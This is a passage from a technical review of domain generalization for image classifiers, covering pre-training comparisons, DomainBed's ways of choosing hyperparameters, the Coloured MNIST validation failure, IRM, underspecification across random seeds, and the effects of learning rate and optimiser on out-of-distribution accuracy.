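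Some of the networks had learned from ImageNet's labels, and others had learned without labels by matching altered copies of the same image (MoCo) or filling in hidden patches (MAE). The smaller version of ImageNet has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, and the larger one has 14 million in about 22,000. The table shows results for ordinary training with standard augmentation. Scores are accuracy in the worst group for Waterbirds and FMoW, accuracy for Camelyon17 and DomainNet, and the macro F1 score, which weights rare and common species equally, for iWildCam.

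| Pre-trained network | Waterbirds | FMoW | Camelyon17 | iWildCam | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, MoCo | 84.7 | 36.2 | 89.9 | 34.0 | 47.5 |
| ResNet50, MoCo | 82.5 | 36.4 | 90.9 | 34.5 | 44.2 |
| ViT, MAE | 81.7 | 39.1 | 93.7 | 28.4 | 43.6 |
| ViT, labels, small ImageNet | 76.3 | 34.5 | 90.1 | 38.9 | 47.7 |
| ResNet50, labels, small ImageNet | 80.7 | 34.9 | 85.5 | 32.2 | 40.9 |
| ViT, labels, large ImageNet | 88.5 | 37.9 | 93.9 | 39.0 | 47.4 |
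| ResNet50, labels, large ImageNet | 82.9 | 37.2 | 93.7 | 40.9 | 49.8 |

MAE was among the best starting points for tumour slides and the worst for wildlife photographs. Pre-training with labels helped on the photographs. Liu and colleagues suggest that slides and satellite images contain no single main object, so features of small patches matter more for them than the object categories a network learns from labels.

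The ResNet50 pre-trained with labels on the smaller ImageNet did worst on Camelyon17, about eight points behind the leaders. It is also the most similar to the network that Wiles and colleagues used, so their choice of network may explain much of why pre-training did poorly on tumour slides in their study. Liu and colleagues cannot settle the question, because they compared seven pre-trained networks and none trained from scratch. They chose settings with OOD validation on the WILDS datasets and ID validation on DomainNet.

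### Comparisons since 2025

In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained networks both from scratch and with pre-training. They tested 26 methods on eight datasets under the three shifts from Wiles and colleagues, separately and in combination, using more than 100,000 models. On Camelyon17, a ResNet50 reached 75.9% from scratch and 86.8% with ImageNet pre-training. Pre-training helped all but one method on Camelyon17 and every method on iWildCam.

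The choice of learning rates may partly explain why Wiles and colleagues saw much less benefit from pre-training than Jeon and colleagues. The lowest rate Wiles and colleagues tried was 0.0001, while Jeon and colleagues went down to 0.00001 on real datasets. Small learning rates keep a network closer to its pre-trained weights, so tuning may partly determine whether pre-training helps. Neither group tested this directly.

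Jeon and colleagues conclude that heuristic augmentation did best overall. On the five datasets where they controlled the shift, the four augmentation recipes averaged 69.8% accuracy without pre-training, against 62.4% for a plain ResNet18. The training sets in this experiment had at most 1,600 images, so heuristic augmentation can work even when data are scarce. It also raised accuracy when there was no shift, which suggests that some of the gain came from moving along the line that relates ID and OOD accuracy rather than rising above it.

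The case is weaker on their three real datasets (Camelyon17, iWildCam and FMoW). Without pre-training, the recipes averaged 51.2%, below both a plain ResNet18 (53.9%) and a plain ResNet50 (52.6%). With pre-training they averaged 68.3%, against 61.6% for the ResNet18 and 67.8% for the ResNet50. It is unclear which baseline is fair, because Jeon and colleagues say all methods use ResNet18 but list the same memory use for augmentation on iWildCam as for ResNet50. If they did use a ResNet50, augmentation added only half a percentage point to the pre-trained average.

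DeepMind did not test CycleGAN, but it did test L2D, which learns to restyle training images. L2D had the highest accuracy on Camelyon17 in the main comparison, both when trained from scratch (86.3%) and with pre-training (94.9%). It did worse than a plain ResNet50 on iWildCam and FMoW. Learned augmentation seems to help when the domains differ in something a generator can change, such as staining.

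Spurious correlation was the hardest of the three shifts, and adding another shift to it barely lowered accuracy. Methods that helped under one shift also tended to help under the others, which is somewhat more encouraging than the changing method rankings that Wiles and colleagues found.

Specialised algorithms have also shown little advantage over simpler methods in other fields. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) reports that, with ID validation, no alternative training objective did significantly better than ERM overall. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) found only marginal gains over ERM for specialised methods that combine several types of data. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) uses style transfer to create 4,800 combinations of subject and style. Its ranking of algorithms changed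 as the number of groups grew, but simple rebalancing stayed competitive.

Methods that protect strong pre-training are an exception. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) started from a network pre-trained on 400 million captioned images. Across five datasets, ERM averaged 65.5% on unseen domains. CORAL, which makes the features of different domains statistically similar, averaged 65.0%. CLIPood, which keeps the network close to its pre-trained weights and outputs, averaged 78.1%. On images that the pre-trained network had matched poorly to their labels, CLIPood fell to 57.1% and ERM to 47.0%.

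Wiles and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell from a dataset alone which method would suit it. In *OOD-Chameleon*, Jiang and Teney (2024) trained a small network to choose between ERM and four methods for handling unbalanced groups. It chose before any classifier was trained, using properties such as the size of the training set and the strength of its shifts. On tasks made from photographs of faces, the average worst-group error was 47.7% with the network's choices, 49.8% with the best single method and 44.9% with perfect choices. On photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, the same network's choices gave an error of 39.0%, against 40.1% for the best single method. In these experiments the network relied on labels for the attribute that might shift, and its options did not include pre-training or augmentation.

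## DomainBed and the choice of hyperparameters without target data

Hyperparameter tuning needs a score to maximise, but a developer cannot compute a model's score on an unseen domain. Before 2020, some researchers who trained models for unseen domains chose hyperparameters using little-studied rules of thumb. Others did not say how they chose them, so they may have used the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a software testbed, DomainBed, to compare training algorithms under equal conditions, and they treated the method of choosing hyperparameters as part of the experiment.

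DomainBed's first release has seven image datasets. Rotated MNIST and Coloured MNIST contain handwritten digits with artificial shifts. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet show objects in several styles, such as photographs, clip art and sketches. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita has pictures of wild animals from cameras at four locations. In each experiment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain and trained on the others.

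"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compared ERM with eight alternatives. Four of these, including DANN and CORAL, train the network to produce features with similar distributions in every source domain. Group DRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors, Mixup blends images from different domains, and MLDG simulates shifts between source domains during training. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims to learn features that predict the label in the same way in every source domain.

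The DomainBed study drew 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and hidden domain. For ResNet50, the larger network, the settings included learning rates from 0.00001 to about 0.0003, batches of 8 to 45 images, and different amounts of weight decay and dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training). The whole experiment ran three times, with new settings, starting weights and data splits each time, for a total of 45,900 networks. Except on the digit datasets, every network was a ResNet50 that started from ImageNet weights and trained on augmented images. DomainBed therefore shows how much the choice of settings matters when a developer already uses pre-training and augmentation.

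### Three ways to choose the settings

For pooled ID validation, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held back 20% of the images in every source domain and combined them into one validation set. This makes sense if the target resembles the sources.

Leave-one-domain-out validation simulates testing on a new domain. For each combination of hyperparameters, the developer holds out each source domain in turn, trains a network on the others, and tests it on the held-out domain. The developer then takes the combination with the highest average accuracy and uses it to train a final network on all the source domains. This method assumes that the target domain comes from the same population as the source domains.

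The oracle method chooses settings by their accuracy on held-out target images. No real developer could do this, but it gives an idea of how much a better choice of settings could improve accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited the oracle's advantage by testing each combination of settings on the target only once, at the end of training. Because of this limit and some random variation, the oracle can do slightly worse than ID validation, as it did for ERM on Office-Home (67.1% against 67.5%).

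| How the settings were chosen | ERM, average over seven datasets | Best average of any algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ID validation | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) |

Leave-one-domain-out validation looks the most realistic but gave the lowest averages. Most of its disadvantage came from Coloured MNIST. Without that dataset, ERM averaged 69.5% with pooled ID validation, 68.7% with leave-one-domain-out validation and 70.7% with the oracle. Most of the oracle's remaining advantage came from Terra Incognita, where it raised ERM's accuracy from 47.2% to 52.7%, with a gain of nine points at one of the four camera locations.

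Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes an algorithm should specify how to choose its settings, and should label oracle results as such. Researchers still follow different practices. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports results for models chosen on data from the test domain, and openly compares this to consulting an oracle. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* uses only source data to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Accuracies from these two kinds of study are not comparable.

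### The strength of ordinary training

With pooled ID validation, ERM beat the best earlier results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz could find on four standard datasets. For example, it reached 85.7% on PACS, against a previous best of 84.5%, and 67.5% on Office-Home, against 65.5%. The researchers suspect that the gains came from a larger network, strong augmentation, careful tuning and, on Rotated MNIST, more training data. They did not vary these factors one at a time, so the DomainBed results don't show how many points tuning contributed. They note that standard techniques for raising ID accuracy were also very effective at raising OOD accuracy, which fits the trend that Miller and colleagues later described.

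None of the eight alternatives beat ERM's average by more than a point under any of the three ways of choosing hyperparameters. A later algorithm, SWAD, has beaten ERM by a few points, though not by enough to solve the problem. SWAD averages the network's weights over many training steps, which tends to give a solution where small changes in the weights barely raise the loss. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, SWAD averaged 72.9% over five datasets and ERM averaged 69.6%. With two networks pre-trained on ImageNet without labels, SWAD's margins were 3.3 and 2.0 points.

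### Coloured MNIST, where validation favours the wrong rule

On Coloured MNIST, ID validation can fail completely. Each image shows a handwritten digit in one of two colours, and the task is to classify the digit into one of two groups. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that a random 25% of the labels are wrong, and that colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the last. Because of the wrong labels, even a network that recognises every shape perfectly agrees with the label only 75% of the time.

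Suppose the domain with 10% agreement is the target. The network could learn to go by colour or by shape:

| Rule | Source domain with 90% agreement | Source domain with 80% agreement | Pooled validation | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The colour rule is the most accurate rule on the pooled source data, even for a network that also recognises shapes, because colour is more often right when colour and shape point to different labels. It scores ten points higher than the shape rule in ID validation, so a developer who relies on ID validation will choose it and lose 65 points in the target.

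Leaving one source domain out doesn't help, because a network that learns the colour rule from one source domain scores 80% or 90% on the other, an average of 85%, while the shape rule again scores 75%. The two source domains differ in how strongly colour and label go together, but the same colour goes with the same label in both. The developer therefore can't tell from the source data that this could reverse.

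The DomainBed results match this arithmetic closely. With ID validation, none of the nine algorithms exceeded 10.5% on the reversed domain. ERM's average of 52.0% for the dataset obscures this failure, since ERM scored 10.0% on that domain and about 73% on each of the other two. Those two are easier targets because the reversed domain is then one of the sources, so colour agrees with the label in half or slightly less of the pooled source images and the network has to learn shape.

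Leave-one-domain-out validation failed even on these easier targets, where ERM scored only about 46%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not explain this, but it is probably because Coloured MNIST has just three domains. One is the target and another is left out for validation, so the network trains on a single domain. It learns that domain's colour rule, which is mostly wrong in the domain left out. If the sources have 80% and 10% agreement, a well-trained network scores 10% when trained on the first and validated on the second, and 20% the other way round. A network that has learned nothing scores 50%, so settings that prevent learning get the highest average.

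### IRM and the oracle

The inventors of IRM introduced Coloured MNIST to demonstrate it, and the dataset suits it well. Let $f$ be a network whose output is the log-odds of one label against the other, and let $R^e(f)$ be its average loss in source domain $e$. The practical version of IRM minimises

$$\sum_e R^e(f)+\lambda\sum_e\left(\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w\,f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}.$$

The first sum is the ordinary loss. The second is a penalty that is large if multiplying the network's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss in some domain.

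A network that relies on colour cannot avoid this penalty. The correct log-odds given the colour are $\ln(0.9/0.1)\approx2.2$ in the domain with 90% agreement and $\ln(0.8/0.2)\approx1.4$ in the domain with 80% agreement. A network that outputs 1.7 in both is underconfident in the first domain and overconfident in the second. For shape, the correct value is $\ln(0.75/0.25)\approx1.1$ in both domains, so a network that relies on shape incurs no penalty. If $\lambda$ is large enough, the shape rule has the lower total loss, even though its ordinary loss is higher.

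The result then depends on the hyperparameter $\lambda$, which ranged from 0.1 to 100,000 in DomainBed. With a very small $\lambda$, IRM is almost the same as ERM and learns to use colour, which gives the best accuracy on the validation images. ID validation therefore probably favours settings that make IRM behave like ERM.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that IRM averaged 51.8% on Coloured MNIST with ID validation and 70.2% with the oracle. On the reversed domain alone, it scored 10.1% with ID validation and 65.2% with the oracle. Both selection methods chose from the same random settings, so the search had produced networks that had largely learned shape, but a developer without target data would not have selected them.

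ERM gained much less from the oracle. Its accuracy on the reversed domain rose from 10.0% to 30.0%, which is still worse than guessing. The search covered the learning rate, the batch size and similar settings, none of which makes the network more likely to rely on shape. De Silva and colleagues found something similar with photographs, where tuning helped once the search included a weight for the foreign images.

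IRM's success on the digits does not carry over to photographs. Ye and colleagues used target data to choose hyperparameters for Coloured MNIST and CelebA, a collection of face photographs, because they doubted that ID validation suits strong spurious correlations. IRM scored 60.2% on the digits, twice ERM's 29.9%, but on the faces it scored 85.4% to ERM's 87.2%. For NICO, which shows animals and vehicles in different surroundings, they used a separate OOD validation set. IRM scored 73.3% and ERM 72.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

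### Better validation data without the target

If a spurious correlation in the validation images causes the bad choice, removing it should help, and Li and colleagues do this using only source data. They train a network to predict which source domain an image came from, given the image and its label. On Coloured MNIST, colour helps the network do this because it agrees with the label more often in one source domain than in the other. They then pair each validation image with the opposite-label image whose representation in this network is most similar. A red digit from one class usually gets a red partner from the other, so colour barely predicts the label in the new validation set.

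With this change alone, ERM rose from 10.0% to 30.7% on the reversed domain, about as high as with the oracle in DomainBed. IRM rose from 10.2% to 40.1%, well short of its result with the oracle. When Li and colleagues balanced the training images in the same way, ERM reached 69.7%. The pattern was similar on face photographs in which wearing a hat is linked to having a beard. ERM's accuracy on the reversed domain rose from 16.8% to 37.4% with balanced validation images, and to 61.0% when the training images were balanced too. Better validation data made it easier to pick out the better networks, but most of the networks were still poor until the training data changed.

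The method depends on differences between the source domains. If colour had agreed with the label 85% of the time in both, it would not have helped identify the domain, and training would not have pushed Li and colleagues' network to represent colour. IRM's penalty for the colour rule would also have been zero.

Validation data can also come from a domain outside the training set. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, tried this with records of 30,680 intensive-care patients from hospitals across the United States. The task was to predict from the first 48 hours of a stay whether the patient would die in hospital. They trained on three regions, validated on patients from hospitals with no recorded region, and tested on the South.

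To create a spurious correlation, they added a feature that copied the outcome but was sometimes wrong. In the strongest version, it was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the training regions, 50% in the validation domain and 90% in the South. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a patient who died gets a higher risk score than one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. ERM scored 0.305 when they chose settings on the training regions and 0.678 when they chose them on the validation domain. Without the added feature, ERM scored about 0.87.

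The gain is large, but they had deliberately placed the validation domain between the training regions and the target. The gain also disappeared quickly as the correlation weakened. When the feature was wrong for 20%, 30% and 40% of training patients, ERM scored 0.694 with ID validation and 0.697 with the separate domain. On the original records and on chest X-rays from a foreign hospital, ID validation did slightly better. An extra domain seems to help choose settings only if it breaks a correlation the network would otherwise rely on.

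For shifts in style or surroundings, even validating on the target data may help little. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* reports tests on DomainNet and on NICO++, a larger relative of NICO, with training on three domains and testing on three others. Oracle selection beat ID validation by 0.07 to 1.26 points, but by only 0.04 to 0.72 points when a single combination of settings had to be chosen for all three targets. Part of the oracle's gain evidently came from fitting the settings to one particular target, and that part would not carry over to another.

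### A selection rule tested on new datasets

In some of these experiments, ID validation missed a small but real gain that a better rule might capture. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, looked for such a rule and tested it on datasets not used to design it. Using separate datasets matters because a researcher who tries many rules on one benchmark will eventually find one that does well there by luck.

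Zaveri first compared two scores for choosing hyperparameters on PACS and a collection of product reviews. One was pooled ID validation. The other left out each source domain in turn and averaged the mean accuracy on the left-out domains with the accuracy on the worst of them. Each search tried 100 combinations of settings, and Zaveri repeated it ten times. With the better of two search methods, target accuracy on PACS was 0.12 points lower under the second score than under pooled ID validation, well within the uncertainty. On the reviews it was 0.34 points lower, and accuracy fell in nine of the ten repetitions.

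The main study used a fixed pool of 64 combinations of settings for every task, so that all rules chose from the same candidates. The settings were two learning rates (one expressed as a ratio to the other), weight decay, dropout, label smoothing (training towards slightly less certain labels) and a parameter of the optimiser. Zaveri froze all but the last block and final layer of a pre-trained ResNet18 and trained it for only 200 steps, without augmentation.

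On VLCS and Office-Home, Zaveri measured the target accuracy of all 64 combinations and used the results to design a rule. It first keeps the 16 combinations with the highest pooled validation accuracy. Among these it selects the combination $c$ with the highest

$$R(c)=\bar A(c)-\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^{m}\big(A_e(c)-\bar A(c)\big)^2},$$

where $A_e(c)$ is the accuracy on source domain $e$ after training on the other sources, and $\bar A(c)$ is the mean over all $m$ source domains. The square root is the standard deviation, so the rule favours settings that do well on average and about equally well everywhere. Zaveri averaged $R(c)$ over three training runs.

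Zaveri then froze the rule and applied it to 14 target domains from two new datasets. Four were the camera locations of Terra Incognita, and ten were car models in SVIRO, a set of computer-generated images of back seats where the task is to recognise what occupies them. Compared with pooled ID validation, the rule raised balanced accuracy by 0.097 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. Balanced accuracy weights every class equally, and the average weights both datasets equally. The rule did better on five targets and worse on nine.

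| Dataset | Average change in target accuracy | Targets with a gain | Targets with a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | +0.444 points | 2 | 2 |
| SVIRO | −0.251 points | 3 | 7 |
| Both, equally weighted | +0.097 points | 5 | 9 |

Individual targets changed by much more, from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location to a loss of 4.3 points in one car. In all 14 cases, the rule found settings with a higher $R(c)$ than the settings that pooled validation chose, so the search worked, but a higher score did not reliably mean higher accuracy in the target. The rule also required much more computation, with 4,896 training runs on top of the 2,688 for pooled validation.

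Random variation between training runs was large compared with the effects. Across runs with the same settings, target accuracy typically had a standard deviation of 2.3 points on Terra Incognita and 1.2 on SVIRO. In 11 of the 14 tasks, whether the new rule or pooled validation did better depended on the random seed.

After the main test, Zaveri compared nine variants of the rule on all four datasets. The original rule did best, with an average gain of 0.086 points, and most of the others lowered accuracy. The interval from the main test includes both gains and losses of most of a point. The study covers only one small network with very short training, so it does not show that every rule based on held-out domains fails. But developers have little reason to do the extra runs until someone shows a benefit on new datasets.

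Leaving out a domain might be a worse guide for several reasons, even though it looks much more like deployment. Zaveri suggests that the shifts between the source domains may differ from the shift to the target. The method also evaluates networks trained on fewer domains than the final one, for example two instead of three, and the best settings may differ. A score that subtracts a standard deviation or uses the worst domain is also sensitive to noise in a single measurement. The experiments cannot separate these explanations.

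### What ID validation can and cannot do

Zaveri's development tasks also provide the best evidence for ID validation, because the target accuracy of every combination is known. Across the 64 combinations, the rank correlation between pooled validation accuracy and target accuracy averaged 0.81 on VLCS and 0.94 on Office-Home. The combination with the highest validation accuracy was on average only 0.94 points less accurate on the target than the best of the 64. This may overstate the loss, since luck usually inflates the highest of many noisy results.

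On the eight tasks, the best combination of settings beat the median one by 2.8 to 9.5 points, so the small loss was not due to all settings being about equally good. A developer who picked settings at random could easily have lost several points, and ID validation avoided most of that loss.

A high correlation over the whole pool does not guarantee a good final choice. On Office-Home, mean accuracy on left-out domains had an even higher correlation with target accuracy than pooled validation did (0.98), yet choosing by it lost an average of 2.06 points over the eight tasks. A score can easily separate bad settings from good ones and still misorder the top few, from which the developer picks one.

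In these tasks, changing the settings moved the network along the line between ID and OOD accuracy. Settings that made it better at recognising a chair in the source styles generally did the same for the new style. ID validation is a usable guide here, although it cannot choose between settings that tie on the validation images. It misleads when the sources share a correlation that weakens or reverses in the target and is strong enough to improve a network's accuracy on the source data. The ranking of the settings can then be reversed, as with colour and shape, and a more thorough search makes the choice worse because it finds the settings that exploit the correlation best.

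Without target data, the developer cannot fully check which case applies. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that every algorithm for unseen domains rests on an untestable assumption about what stays the same, and choosing hyperparameters requires one too. Knowledge of the task can still help, for example if a pathologist knows that one hospital sends mostly malignant slides, as in the case Grisi and colleagues describe.

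Most of the accuracy lost to a shift stays lost even when the settings are chosen perfectly. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, a ResNet50 with ordinary training scored 96.3% on PACS when the training and test images came from the same distribution, but 85.5% on unseen styles, a drop of 10.8 points. On Office-Home it dropped 13.9 points, from 80.4% to 66.5%. In DomainBed, choosing ERM's settings with the oracle instead of ID validation gained 1.4 points on PACS and nothing on Office-Home. The oracle's choice was limited to 20 combinations, and a wider search might find better ones. Within the usual ranges, though, tuning mostly determines whether a developer gets the accuracy that the training data and starting weights allow. Improving on that requires changing the data or the weights.

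## Models with equal validation accuracy that differ under shift

Training runs with the same settings but different random seeds produce different networks. The seed determines the starting values of any untrained weights and the order of the training examples. In Zaveri's experiments, which of two selection rules did better often depended on the seed. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this variation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Such models may respond very differently to new kinds of data.

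In one image experiment, researchers trained 50 ResNet50 classifiers on ImageNet with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points between networks. On pixelated copies of the photographs, average accuracy was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. The test set has 50,000 photographs, so the chance selection of photographs can't explain a spread of that size.

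Large-scale pre-training did not remove the problem. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe a similar pattern in a network pre-trained on 300 million images when only the fine-tuning seed changed. They also warn that a network's accuracy on one kind of corruption may be a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

One medical experiment used networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. On photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, performance varied between seeds by more than the ordinary validation results would suggest (p = 0.007). In a similar test with photographs of skin conditions, overall accuracy was stable across seeds but accuracy for particular skin types was not. Networks that predict kidney injury from hospital records differed in how much they relied on the hospital's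 routines instead of the patient's physiology. These networks also differed in the type of unit they used, so the seed may not explain all of the difference.

### Why validation accuracy cannot separate them

For example, suppose a classifier outputs $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ describes an animal's shape and $x_2$ its background, and the two are always equal in the training and validation data. Only the sum $w_1+w_2$ then affects the output, so all classifiers with the same sum have the same validation accuracy. If the target data reverses the backgrounds, so that $x_2=-x_1$, the output becomes $(w_1-w_2)x_1$, and the classifier is right only if $w_1>w_2$.

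Ordinary gradient descent never changes the difference $w_1-w_2$, because equal features give both weights the same update. The difference keeps its random starting value, so the seed determines whether the classifier works in the target domain. Pre-training could supply a better starting value, and augmentation that changes the backgrounds would make the two features unequal, but a larger validation set would do neither.

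Choosing among the 50 ImageNet networks by validation accuracy could lose about 5 percentage points of accuracy on pixelated photographs. If the networks' accuracies on these photographs follow a normal distribution, the best network should score about 25%. If those accuracies are also unrelated to validation accuracy, the network with the highest validation accuracy should score 19.7% on average, the same as one drawn at random.

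### Large learning rates and rare counterexamples

A seed that happens to do well under shift is of little use to other developers, but some hyperparameters have systematic effects. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images that contain a shortcut, a simple feature that usually matches the label. In the datasets they built from digits and small photographs, the shortcut was unrelated to the label at test time. They raised the learning rate until training broke down. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy in each range.

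| Dataset | Correct feature | Shortcut | Network | Learning rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | Shape of the digit | Colour | ResNet18 | 0.001–0.25 | 68.3–91.5% |
| Double MNIST | Left digit | Brighter right digit | ResNet50 | 0.001–0.1 | 42.0–95.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object | Type of corruption | ResNet18 | 0.001–0.5 | 35.2–47.8% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Object | Attached digit | ResNet18 | 0.001–0.25 | 26.2–47.5% |
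| MNIST-CIFAR | Object | Attached digit | Fully connected | 0.001–0.01 | 35.2–35.4% |

Larger learning rates generally gave higher accuracy, although the fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR barely changed. The benefit was smaller on CelebA's face photographs, where models can use hair colour as a shortcut for predicting gender. With a pre-trained transformer and learning rates from 0.0000001 to 0.0001, accuracy in the worst group ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%, which is still worse than random guessing.

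Tuning other settings also works. In a separate comparison on Coloured MNIST with a ResNet18, the best learning rate gave 92.2%, the best momentum 91.2% and the best batch size 90.3%. Combining a high learning rate with a penalty on large weights gave 94.3%. Barsbey and colleagues argue for large learning rates partly because they also make networks easier to compress, which the other settings do less consistently.

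Their explanation starts from the observation that networks learn simple features first. Early in training, the network classifies by colour and gets the few images with an unusual colour wrong. A large learning rate makes the network's outputs grow quickly, so these errors become very confident. Let $k$ be the size of the outputs, and suppose the gap between the scores of two classes is $k$ for every image. The losses on a correctly and a wrongly classified image are

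$$\ell_{\mathrm{right}}=\ln(1+e^{-k})\approx e^{-k},\qquad \ell_{\mathrm{wrong}}=\ln(1+e^{k})\approx k,$$

where the approximations hold for large $k$. In the Coloured MNIST training set, 2.5% of the images contradict the shortcut. If the network gets exactly those images wrong, they contribute about 10% of the total loss at $k=1$ and 95% at $k=5$. The large learning rate thus gives the exceptions more weight, much like the weighted loss of De Silva and colleagues, but without anyone having to identify them.

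Two findings support this account, though neither proves the cause. Across networks, test accuracy was strongly correlated with the peak share of the loss that came from the exceptions during training. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, a high learning rate for the first 1,000 steps gave almost the full benefit, as expected if the effect arises early. The mechanism works by amplifying exceptions, so it cannot help when the training set has none, and it would presumably amplify mislabelled images too.

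ID validation could probably have found the better learning rate on this version of Coloured MNIST, because shape always agrees with the label. In the DomainBed version, colour was the more accurate rule on the source data. If a network is always right when the colour matches the digit, which happens for 97.5% of the source images but only 10% of the test images, then test accuracies of 68.3% and 91.5% correspond to ID accuracies of about 99.1% and 99.8%. The validation score would rank the two networks correctly, but they would differ by less than one point, compared with 23 points on the test images.

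### The optimiser decides which features the network learns

*How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?* (Yoshida and Nitanda, 2025) reports much larger reversals among networks with nearly perfect validation accuracy. The paper studies preconditioning, in which the optimiser multiplies the gradient by a matrix before updating the weights. Developers usually do this to speed up training, but it also affects which parts of the input the network relies on.

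In their analysis the matrix is $\Sigma^p$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and $p$ is a number. A direction in which the inputs have variance $v$ influences learning in proportion to $v^{p+1}$. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, it has 100 times the influence under ordinary gradient descent ($p=0$), the same influence at $p=-1$, and one hundredth of the influence at $p=-2$. For a single artificial neuron with Gaussian inputs, Yoshida and Nitanda prove that every $p$ reaches the same final loss, while larger values of $p$ make the neuron more sensitive to high-variance directions.

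Yoshida and Nitanda tested this on MNIST digits by adding faint noise specific to each digit class. The digit's shape accounts for most of the pixel variation, while the noise matters most in directions where the pixels otherwise vary little. A small network could learn to identify the digits from either. In one target distribution, shape still predicted the class but the noise was mismatched, and in the other the reverse was true. They chose each optimiser's hyperparameters using in-distribution validation.

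| Optimiser | Approximate $p$ | ID accuracy | Target with reliable shapes | Target with reliable noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 1 | 99.2–99.3% | 67.3% | 36.3% |
| Gradient descent | 0 | 99.5% | 61.1% | 47.8% |
| Adam | −0.5 | 99.9–100.0% | 49.7% | 68.6% |
| K-FAC | −1 | 100.0% | 21.6% | 88.7% |

A developer who chose the optimiser by ID accuracy would pick K-FAC, which is the best choice for one target and the worst for the other. Because the training data are the same in both cases, a selection rule that uses only source data must make the same choice for both targets, so it cannot choose the best optimiser for each.

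Varying $p$ within a single optimiser, AdaHessian, had a similar effect. At $p=1$, AdaHessian scored 75.8% with reliable shapes and 23.7% with reliable noise, compared with 17.3% and 85.8% at $p=-2$.

The pattern was less regular on CIFAR-10 photographs. Yoshida and Nitanda replaced the photographs' low-variance components with noise specific to each class and used a convolutional network. K-FAC scored 18.6% when the photographs were reliable and 76.1% when the noise was reliable, though both results varied widely between runs. Every other optimiser did better on the photographs and scored below 14% on the noise. Adam scored close to gradient descent. The theory explains the two extremes better than the order of the optimisers between them, and both experiments rely on artificial noise.

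Information about the target can also enter through the range of settings chosen for the search. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* warns that researchers can use target results to narrow this range and then search within it using only ID data.

### When higher ID accuracy means lower OOD accuracy

Yoshida and Nitanda deliberately created their conflict between features. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for a similar conflict in existing datasets, starting with the tumour slides in Camelyon17. They took ten networks that Koh and colleagues had trained with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each. Using ten new seeds per network and one to ten passes through the data, they produced 1,000 classifiers.

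For nearly all of the ten networks, the retrained classifiers with higher ID accuracy had lower accuracy at the unseen hospital. The number of passes caused most of the variation, and the new seeds caused little. But the differences in ID accuracy were small, and some of the patterns were visible only in enlarged plots.

To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues also trained 24 last layers at a time with a penalty for relying on the same features. If $g_i(h)$ is the largest output of classifier $i$ for the frozen features $h$ of an image, the penalty is

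$$\sum_{h}\sum_{i<j}\nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h).$$

The gradient $\nabla_h g_i$ gives the direction in which changing the features most increases the output, so the penalty is large when two classifiers respond to the same changes. Among the more varied classifiers trained with this penalty, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell. The classifiers that were most accurate on slides from the new hospital were less accurate than some others on slides from the training hospitals.

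Earlier studies could easily have missed this trade-off. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted only the classifiers trained for ten passes, from all ten networks together. The points then formed a vertical line, with almost equal ID accuracies and widely varying OOD accuracies. A large earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues had found such lines and reported no trade-offs.

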